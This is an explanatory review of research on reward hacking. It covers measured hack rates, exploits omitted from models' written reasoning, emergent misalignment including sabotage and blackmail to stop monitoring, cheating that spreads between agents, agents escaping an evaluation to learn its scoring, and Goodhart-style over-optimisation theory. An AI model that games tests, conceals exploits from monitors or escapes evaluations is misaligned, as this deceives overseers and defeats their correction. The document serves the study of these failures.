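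They collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Their detector, a panel of language models, flagged 28.3% of the competition solutions and 37.4% of the exam solutions, but only 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems. These figures include wrong answers that the models reached by similar shortcuts. Among answers that the grader marked correct, the flagged share was highest for GPT-4.1, at 44.1%, and lowest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 8.2%.

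To test the detector, Ren and colleagues had specialists with doctorates label 300 solutions. The detector missed 39% of the solutions that the specialists considered hacked and flagged 17% of those they considered sound. Because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds. This holds for the labelled sample, where 35% of the solutions were hacks. With the same error rates, however, the detector would overestimate the rate in any group where fewer than about 30% of the solutions were hacks, so the lowest rates in the study are not necessarily underestimates.

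Ren and colleagues also told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instruction, the flagged share fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Of the 8.2 points of lost accuracy, 4.8 came from hacked solutions and 3.4 from apparently sound ones. Much of the original score depended on shortcuts, but the instruction also discouraged some legitimate solutions.

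### What happens in training before hacking begins

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) followed models through training to find what changed before they began to hack. In the main experiment, the researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming-contest problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. A complete set, not used in training, stood in for the true reward.

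The model's score on the flawed tests rose to 86%. Its score on the complete tests reached 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while hacks grew to nearly 65% of attempts.

During training, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked it whether each was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and how a wrong solution might pass. Two other language models scored the replies. The model began to recognise correct solutions at about step 27, to predict the grader's verdict at about step 47, and to explain exploits at about step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of attempts in two successive checks, began only at about step 164.

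The replies predicted later behaviour better than the current hack rate did. Some saved copies of the model hacked in fewer than 5% of attempts but did well on all three questions. Twenty steps later, they hacked in 37% of attempts. Copies that already hacked in 15–30% of attempts but did poorly on the questions were hacking in only 25% by then.

At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued its training with different rewards. When they closed two of the loopholes, the model concentrated on the third and within 60 steps used it in roughly half of its attempts or more. Basing the reward on the complete tests instead cut hacks from 40% to 3% of attempts, but the model could still explain the exploits almost as well as before. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, the hack rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Repairing a grader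 can therefore greatly reduce hacking without removing the model's knowledge of how to do it.

Knowing how a test can fail does not give a model a tendency to exploit it, and an honest software tester needs the same knowledge. The method is also limited in practice. Beigi and colleagues could prepare examples of all three loopholes because they knew them in advance, but developers usually worry about loopholes that nobody has found.

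Outside such experiments, agents have also sought information about graders. In August 2026, METR reported on agents that had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation. It concluded that they did so mainly to learn how the evaluators scored it.

### Exploits that written reasoning omits

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can check it for signs of hacking. In Thaman's benchmark, the models with visible reasoning openly justified 72% of their exploits in it, usually describing the exploit as a practical way to finish the task. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have had little chance of catching the other 28%.

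Hu and colleagues trained four open models on programming tasks with flawed tests and did not reward them for concealing hacks. They found a wider range in how often the models' reasoning omitted or misdescribed the hacks, from about 30% in two Qwen models to nearly 100% in a Gemma and a Llama model.

Penalising a model for what it discloses can make its reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google reported on a training run that had accidentally penalised the model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning. The model disclosed fewer shortcuts but more often took them without disclosing it.

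### Why the rates cannot be pooled

A hack rate in training describes a model under constant pressure to exploit a particular flaw. The 65% rate in Beigi and colleagues' experiment shows how common exploiting that flaw became, but it is weak evidence about models whose graders have different flaws.

Other researchers design evaluations to elicit reward hacking. They may choose very hard problems, as Gui did, or write tests that no program can pass without cheating. Such evaluations are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but their results depend heavily on how the researchers set them up. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found much higher rates of reward hacking when the problem was ambiguous or the tests contradicted the instructions. In those cases, it is also debatable what the model should do.

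None of these studies measures how often exploits occur in ordinary use. Researchers would need a representative sample of real requests, including the many that involve no automatic grader, and a way to recognise exploits in them. Thaman's tasks are closer to ordinary use than the others because they resemble real work and have honest solutions, but Thaman chose tasks that offered shortcuts.

A model's exploit rate also depends on the environment it is tested in. Thaman repeated the benchmark with the same models and tasks, but restricted access to the grader's files and checked each step more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

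The studies count different things, so an average of their percentages would not estimate the hack rate of any real group of agents. Thaman counts runs that contain an exploit, Ren and colleagues count solutions without an acceptable derivation, and Gui records whether a model searched for the answer in any of three attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban did not calculate combined effects in their survey for similar reasons.

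### Broader misbehaviour after learned hacking

A model that learns to hack its tests may also start to misbehave on unrelated tasks. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught models about certain exploits and trained them on programming tasks where those exploits worked. The models learned to use the exploits, and in other evaluations they sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

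Researchers call this spread from a narrow behaviour to general misconduct "emergent misalignment". One explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating on tests with bad character, so training them to cheat also encourages bad character. The most reliable remedy in Anthropic's study, known as inoculation prompting, fits this explanation. The researchers added an instruction during training that described hacking as acceptable. The models still learned to hack, but they did not develop the broader misbehaviour.

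In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked whether earlier training could give the same protection, so that developers would not have to control the instructions in all later training. They trained the open model Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model then expressed this view and kept to it when challenged.

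Jose and Stastny next trained this model and an ordinary copy on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and told both which exploits would pass. In nearly all of its training runs, the document-trained model ended up hacking almost every time. They compared these runs with those in which the ordinary model also learned to hack, using a misalignment score that averages ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or falsely accuse a colleague. The ordinary models that hacked scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and the document-trained ones scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Inoculation prompting kept the ordinary model's score close to that of models that had never hacked.

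The documents had therefore made the problem worse, although the model appeared to believe them. Part of the increase came before any hacking, because the documents alone made the model more willing to use blackmail. But the difference between the two groups remained when Jose and Stastny left out the blackmail test.

They suspect that the documents failed because they had to override an association the model already had. In a second experiment, they used documents to create a new association. These documents described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. After the model trained on them learned to hack, it did give more consequentialist answers to moral questions.

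Both experiments used one model and far less text than a company would use to shape a model's character, so early training on a larger scale might still work. Inoculation prompting may not help in every setting either. Jose and Stastny cite a replication in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models they tested.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

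Developers increasingly let agents read and build on one another's work, so exploits have another way to spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. Passing the test required special-casing, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

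In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents whose instructions omitted it.

When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This may be partly because the cheat showed them how to pass a test that every correct program failed. The acceptance label also mattered, since adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying of the same code from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172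 agents who saw them also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. A planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39% for fresh agents that took over with only written notes.

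Every OpenAI model in the study became more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they tested other model versions with a different exploit. They gave agents ten example programs from a small open model that had learned to hack. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced hacks in 84.9% of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The researchers note that a low rate can also mean that a model failed to recognise or reproduce the exploit. The two studies show that an exploit can pass between agents without further training, but they do not support a general ranking of developers.

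In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents made others less likely to copy a cheat, especially before the record had marked it as accepted. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one labelled as accepted. Hu and colleagues found that code review reduced the number of hacks in the finished work, though reviewing agents sometimes also rejected genuine solutions.

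## How stronger optimisation widens the gap between proxy and true reward

A proxy can track the true reward well until an agent starts to optimise the proxy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

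Whether a proxy is hackable depends only on how it ranks policies. Goodhart's law describes how optimising the proxy changes the true return during training, first improving it and then reducing it.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
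|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score | A coach drafts basketball players by height alone and gets tall players who are less good than their height suggested |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the usual relationship no longer holds | A wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings no longer predict damage |
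| Causal | Intervening on the measure breaks its connection to the goal | A teacher raises test scores by altering them, and no pupil learns more |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | In a story about colonial India, officials pay for dead cobras, so people breed cobras |

Regressional error makes optimisation less useful but not necessarily harmful. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance. A candidate that scores 4 then has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. Expected quality is only half the score, but it still rises with the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the source of the basketball example, describes this form of error as the easiest to deal with, because the designer can use Bayes' rule to discount the score.

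The result changes if large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose candidates have a true quality between 1 and 10, and most receive exactly that as their score, but for one in 1,000 a fault adds a random amount between 100 and 10,000 to the score. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates usually has a quality of about 9.5. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten have the fault, and the winner is almost always the one whose fault added the most. Its expected quality is only 5.5, the same as for a candidate picked at random.

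*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) generalises this result, treating the measure as the goal plus an error term. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal has, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without requiring the goal and the error to be independent.

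Extremal failures are harder to predict than regressional ones. *Embedded Agency* compares extremal failures to extrapolation and regressional ones to interpolation. Typical behaviour stays within the range where the designer observed the relationship between proxy and true reward, but strong optimisation pushes behaviour outside it. Training an agent on a proxy also resembles the cobra story, because the designer creates an incentive and the agent acts on it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that an agent with such an incentive can produce any of the other three effects.

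### What happens to goods that the proxy omits

A proxy can fail even if it measures everything it mentions perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy includes only some of them. They made four main assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so reducing one always makes room for more of another.
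- The proxy never changes, and it increases with every attribute it includes.
- The robot keeps optimising until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

Suppose a video platform values engagement and community well-being, which must add up to 4 units. Negative well-being means the platform does harm. An amount $x$ of either good is worth $100(1 - 2^{-x})$, so each extra unit is worth half as much as the previous one. The proxy counts only engagement.

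| Engagement | Well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 94 |
| 2 | 2 | 150 |
| 4 | 0 | 94 |
| 5 | −1 | −3 |
| 6 | −2 | −202 |
| 8 | −4 | −1,400 |

The first two units of engagement raise true utility. After that, the loss in well-being from each unit outweighs the gain in engagement, and the losses soon become very large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. They also found the exact condition under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, no direction of change can continue without limit while the world stays both feasible and acceptable. Diminishing returns like those in this example are enough to meet the condition.

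The conclusion depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. If something prevents well-being from falling below 1, the robot stops at 3 units of engagement, with utility at about 138, well above its starting value. The conclusion also depends on the model's assumption that all omitted goods compete with the proxy for resources. Some don't, and others may increase along with the proxy.

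Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulated a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. They tried all six pairs of attributes as proxies, and optimising each pair eventually reduced utility below its starting level.

They then considered two ways to prevent the loss. One is for the robot to keep every omitted attribute constant. A suitable proxy then equals the true utility in every state the robot can reach, so the robot can safely optimise it. But this requires the robot to protect many things that nobody has listed. The other is for the person to keep changing the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the time. In the platform example, she would stop rewarding engagement once it reached 2 units. This works only if the robot does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to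 respond. If the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### The geometry of over-optimisation

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explained why the true return can rise and then fall in a Markov decision process. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. In a finite environment, these points fill a solid with flat sides, whose corners correspond to policies that never randomise. Since return is linear in the occupancy measure, each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The proxy and the true reward agree better when the angle between their directions is smaller.

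Suppose the solid is a rectangle, with $x$ between −1 and 1 and $y$ between −1 and 3. The proxy return is $x + y$ and the true return is $x - y/2$. An agent starts at (0, 0) and moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

| Position | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the start | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1), where it reaches a wall | 2 | 0.5 |
| (1, 3), the corner | 4 | −0.5 |

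At first, the agent moves diagonally and both returns rise. At the wall $x = 1$, it can raise the proxy return only by increasing $y$, which lowers the true return. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, an agent that starts away from the walls will improve the true return until it reaches a wall.

When the path reaches a wall, the true return can start to fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the wall. In the example, these angles are about 72 and 45 degrees. If the true return were $x + y/2$, the angle between the rewards would be only 18 degrees and the true return would keep rising to the corner. A larger solid has many walls, and the true return could start to fall at each change of direction. This risk also grows along the path, because the agent gains less and less proxy return per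 unit of distance.

This last fact leads to a rule for stopping early. Let $\theta$ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. She should stop at policy $\pi_i$ when the next step would satisfy

$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1}, \tilde r) - J(\pi_i, \tilde r)}{\lVert \mu_{i+1} - \mu_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert \tilde r \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance between occupancy measures, and $\lVert \tilde r \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's direction. In the rectangle, this gain is 1.41 before the wall and 1 along it. With $\theta$ at 72 degrees, the threshold is about 1.34, so she stops at the wall. With $\theta$ at 18 degrees, the threshold is about 0.45, so she continues to the corner.

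Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in grid worlds, branching trees and randomly generated environments with up to 512 states. They generated pairs of reward functions at random, blended each pair in different proportions to make proxies that were closer to or further from the true reward, and gradually made the agent optimise harder. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return fell from an earlier peak, so the effect requires neither a bug nor a carefully constructed trap. The count includes even tiny falls, and random rewards may differ greatly from those designers write, so the figure is not an estimate of how often real projects fail.

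Early stopping prevented the fall in every case, but the agent lost on average between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ might fall. The designer also has to know $\theta$. If she sets it too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the agent may do as badly as one trained without the rule.

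### More capable agents on nine flawed rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of whether more capable agents hack their rewards more. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

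They sorted the proxies into three kinds. Misweighting means including the right considerations but giving them the wrong weights, such as penalising acceleration too little. An ontological error means using a different quantity to represent the same concept, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A scope error means measuring too small an area or period, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and congestion moves to local streets.

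For the main comparison, they varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand.

| Kind of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sample is too small to rank the three kinds of error, and the researchers designed the proxies to be flawed, so five in nine is not a general failure rate. The four sudden falls are more informative. Pan and colleagues call them phase transitions because networks above a certain size adopted a different strategy instead of a slightly worse version of the old one. For example, small networks let cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones learned to block the on-ramp. A designer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this.

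Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. In Riverraid, larger networks had not reduced the true reward, but longer training on a proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised it and then lowered it. In the traffic task, letting the agent choose its acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same. In the COVID task, more testing gave the agent better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly.

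A fall in true reward was not always clearly a worse outcome. In the COVID task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It counted as a failure because the true reward included a political penalty for restrictions introduced before the public could see a reason for them. In the insulin task, the proxy measured health risk and the true reward measured the patient's expenses. The larger network reduced the risk but used more insulin, which raised expenses overall. Laidlaw and colleagues later treated an insulin proxy as flawed for the opposite reason, that it put price ahead of health. In these cases the two rewards diverged as capability increased, but whether people would regret the result depends on which reward better represents what they want.

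Failures also occurred with proxies that were related to the goal. Over 30 runs of each policy, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks where hacking occurred. The correlation was lower late in training than early on, but still high. Pan and colleagues then tested whether detectors could recognise a bad policy by comparing its actions with a trusted policy's. Each detector performed poorly on at least one task.

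### Fitted curves for learned rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in true reward more precisely in language models. Using human judges would have required a very large number of comparisons, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of the labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

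They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the best. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities to every answer and grows as those probabilities diverge. For best-of-$n$, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

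$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ represents the initial benefit of optimisation and $\beta$ the rate at which that benefit disappears, but their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak is at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it returns to its starting level.

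Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. The fall in gold score rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, because a higher proxy score would then always mean a higher expected gold score. Either the errors had a different distribution or another Goodhart mechanism was at work.

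Larger proxy models and more training data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger language model benefited less from optimisation because it started with a higher gold score. It did not exploit the proxy more, since its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point as a smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model, and only at equal distances. A more capable agent may still be more dangerous if its developers train it further or give it more ways to act.

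Distance is also an imperfect measure of optimisation. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour more than a large, irrelevant one. The constants describe models based on GPT-3 and a gold standard that was also a learned model, so a developer cannot use them to decide when to stop training a current system.

### What later studies have changed

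Later studies have found the same rise and fall with other types of reward. Beigi and colleagues saw it when they trained a model on flawed programming tests, so developers can over-optimise test-based rewards just as they can learned ones. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the information that any grader discards. When a grader gives good and bad work the same score, training favours whichever is easier to produce.

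The Proxy Compression Hypothesis describes reward hacking as an inevitable result of optimising a compressed reward. It predicts that more capable models will move from superficial tricks, such as padding an answer, to manipulating graders and tools. The experiments do not show that reward hacking is inevitable. On the standard tasks in Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 outperformed DeepSeek-R1-Zero without using any exploits, so a model's training evidently matters as well as its capability.

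The gap can also widen when the true score doesn't fall. For example, a robot arm that Luo and colleagues trained on a learned visual reward became more likely to open the right drawer, but also more likely to open the wrong one.

### From misspecification to catastrophe

A lower true return is not necessarily catastrophic. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell nor Karwowski and colleagues tried to establish which models would be informative about human extinction. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractical amount of information about what people want.

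They define catastrophe using two reference values. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the best expected true reward from an agent that understands its environment and maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences. Such an agent might make the world uninhabitable for people. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ chosen between these two values. The baseline and orthogonal values in Marklund and colleagues' later definition of catastrophe play a similar role.

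The main theorem gives a lower limit on the information, in bits, that a safe proxy $\hat r$ must contain about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big)$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an unrelated one. $D$ is the KL divergence between two coin tosses that come up heads with the given probabilities. $D$ is large when an outcome chosen without regard to human preferences is very unlikely to be acceptable. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The attainability $p_{\text{att}}$ is the largest of these chances. If each outcome is attainable only one time in a thousand, the designer has to identify about a thousand safe outcomes before she can expect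 one of them to be attainable.

With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ equal to one in a million, $D$ is about 9 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 9 billion bits, or slightly more than a gigabyte. That much data is possible, but Marklund and colleagues have much larger quantities in mind. They suggest that for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. The practical conclusion depends on these numbers, which do not come from the theorem.

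It also depends on how much the designer can say at once. The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about any other. But a real preference, such as a rule against killing people, applies to an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes in the same group have the same reward, but the groups are still independent. They argue that grouping will not help much, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable in the same environments. This seems doubtful for broad groups. A particular hour-by-hour record of a power grid may be almost impossible to bring about, while "the grid keeps running" may nearly always be attainable in some form. If so, $p_{\text{att}}$ is close to 1 and the limit becomes much smaller.

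Marklund and colleagues also assume that the agent knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They assume that the proxy depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them, and that the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment. Many current systems do not fit these assumptions, because developers stop training early and then deploy a model whose parameters no longer change. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether such a model behaves as if it were still maximising something.

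They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, about an agent that is rewarded for proxy return but penalised for moving away from a harmless default policy. If some of the default policies are better than others, then however little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimisation level lets the agent do better than the contemporary value. Limited capability can therefore be useful as well as safe. But the theorem shows only that such a combination exists. It does not identify one, guarantee that a given proxy has a safe level of optimisation, or set a lower limit on the benefit, which could be tiny.

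Most documented reward hacking has been harmless, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument predicts disaster only from extraordinary competence, so the harmless cases are consistent with it but do not test it. The boat in CoastRunners could do nothing worse than circle a lagoon, however well it optimised its score. Reward hacking has also stayed harmless partly because researchers noticed exploits and changed the reward, which the theorem does not allow. Marklund and colleagues agree that a designer can usually fix any particular failure once she has found it, and they regard continually updating the objective as a promising way to avoid catastrophe.

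Their example of a power grid shows where this might fail. A coding agent earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The recorded results improve while the risk of a major blackout grows. The designer would have to discover the change before the blackout to correct the reward in time. The sudden falls in true reward that Pan and colleagues observed suggest that smaller versions of the agent might give her little warning.

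## How inverse reward design infers the true reward

A designer can usually correct a reward once she has seen it fail, but by then the agent may have caused harm. Inverse reward design tries to prevent some of these failures. The agent works out which true rewards could have led its designer to write the proxy reward, and takes all of them into account when it plans.

Inferring the true reward from a proxy requires some assumption about how the two are related, as Everitt and colleagues showed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer kept the proxy because the agent behaved well with it in training.

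### A robot that meets lava

In the paper's main example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects Rob to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise them. She rewards Rob for reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. This works well until Rob enters a place with lava. The perception system was not trained on lava and classifies it arbitrarily, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary too, and Rob may drive straight in. An early abstract by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has a more ordinary example, in which a designer tests a car's reward on clean roads and the car later drives too fast on snow.

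Alice left lava out of her reward, but this is no evidence that she thinks lava is safe. Rob would have behaved the same way in every test if she had included a large lava penalty, so her tests could not have revealed the omission. Her grass penalty did change Rob's route, and she approved of the result. A robot that knows where Alice tested it can therefore trust what her reward implies about grass and remain uncertain about lava.

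In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell describes how a company might produce the same situation. The company wants to sell household robots that tidy living rooms. It builds a large warehouse whose interior imitates many kinds of home, then hires roboticists and gives them a loose description of what it wants. They adjust the reward until the robot behaves well in the warehouse. In a customer's home, the robot may encounter things that the warehouse did not contain, but it can still use the fact that the roboticists chose its reward for the warehouse.

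### The formal problem

An inverse reward design problem has five parts:

$$\langle\, \mathcal R,\; \tilde M,\; \tilde{\mathcal R},\; \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M),\; \tilde r \,\rangle$$

The robot knows three parts of the designer's reward design problem: the world model $\tilde M$ (here, the training environment), the menu $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of proxies and the agent model $\pi$. It also observes the proxy $\tilde r$ that the designer chose. It does not know the true reward $r^*$, so the inverse reward design problem includes a set $\mathcal R$ of candidates for it. The task is to recover $r^*$ or, in practice, to calculate a posterior, the probability of each candidate given the proxy.

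*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates can differ from the menu. Alice's menu might contain only rewards with weights for grass and dirt, while the candidates also have a weight for lava. The five parts do not include the new environment, so the robot can calculate the posterior before it leaves the warehouse.

### How the designer chooses a proxy

The central assumption is that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this exact for rewards that are weighted sums of features. With true weights $w^*$ and proxy weights $\tilde w$, the probability of choosing a proxy is

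$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\; \mathbb E\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,\big]\Big)$$

This is the observation model. The expectation is the true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in training. To predict that behaviour, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the designer expects the robot to act approximately optimally, so that a trajectory's probability is proportional to $\exp(\tilde w^\top\phi(\xi))$.

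The number $\beta$ represents how good the designer is at choosing a proxy. If one proxy produces behaviour worth one unit more than another's, she is $e^\beta$ times as likely to choose it. When $\beta = 0$, she chooses at random, and the robot learns nothing from her choice. When $\beta$ is large, she almost always chooses a proxy as good as any on the menu.

This exponential rule is a common model of human choice in psychology and economics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it for a person who settles for an option that is good enough. If an observer knows only how far the person's choices fall short of the best option on average, many choice rules would fit. The exponential rule has the highest entropy of these, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$.

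Since the reward is linear, the robot can summarise the proxy's effect by its average feature counts in training, $\tilde\phi = \mathbb E[\phi(\xi)]$, and the true return is $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$. The proxy's weights affect the probability only through these counts, so the robot draws the same conclusions from any two grass penalties that keep it off the grass in training. It would also ignore a lava penalty that Alice had added as a precaution if there was no lava in training.

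### From the proxy to the posterior

The observation model gives the probability of a proxy when the true reward is known, but the robot needs the reverse. Bayes' rule provides it. The posterior probability of a candidate $w$ is proportional to its prior probability $P(w)$, meaning its probability before the robot sees the proxy, times the probability that a designer with true weights $w$ would have chosen this proxy:

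$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top\phi_{v}\big)\,dv$$

The integral runs over every proxy $v$ on the menu, and $\phi_v$ is the average feature count that $v$ produces in training. If the menu is finite, the integral is a sum.

The normaliser $\tilde Z(w)$ is easy to confuse with the normaliser in Bayes' rule, which adds up the results for all candidate true rewards so that the posterior probabilities total 1. The Bayes normaliser is the same for every candidate, so the robot can leave it until the end. But $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up proxies, and its value differs between candidates, so the robot has to calculate it for each one. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mixed up the two and worried about "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole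 paper", but raised the paper's score after a clarification.

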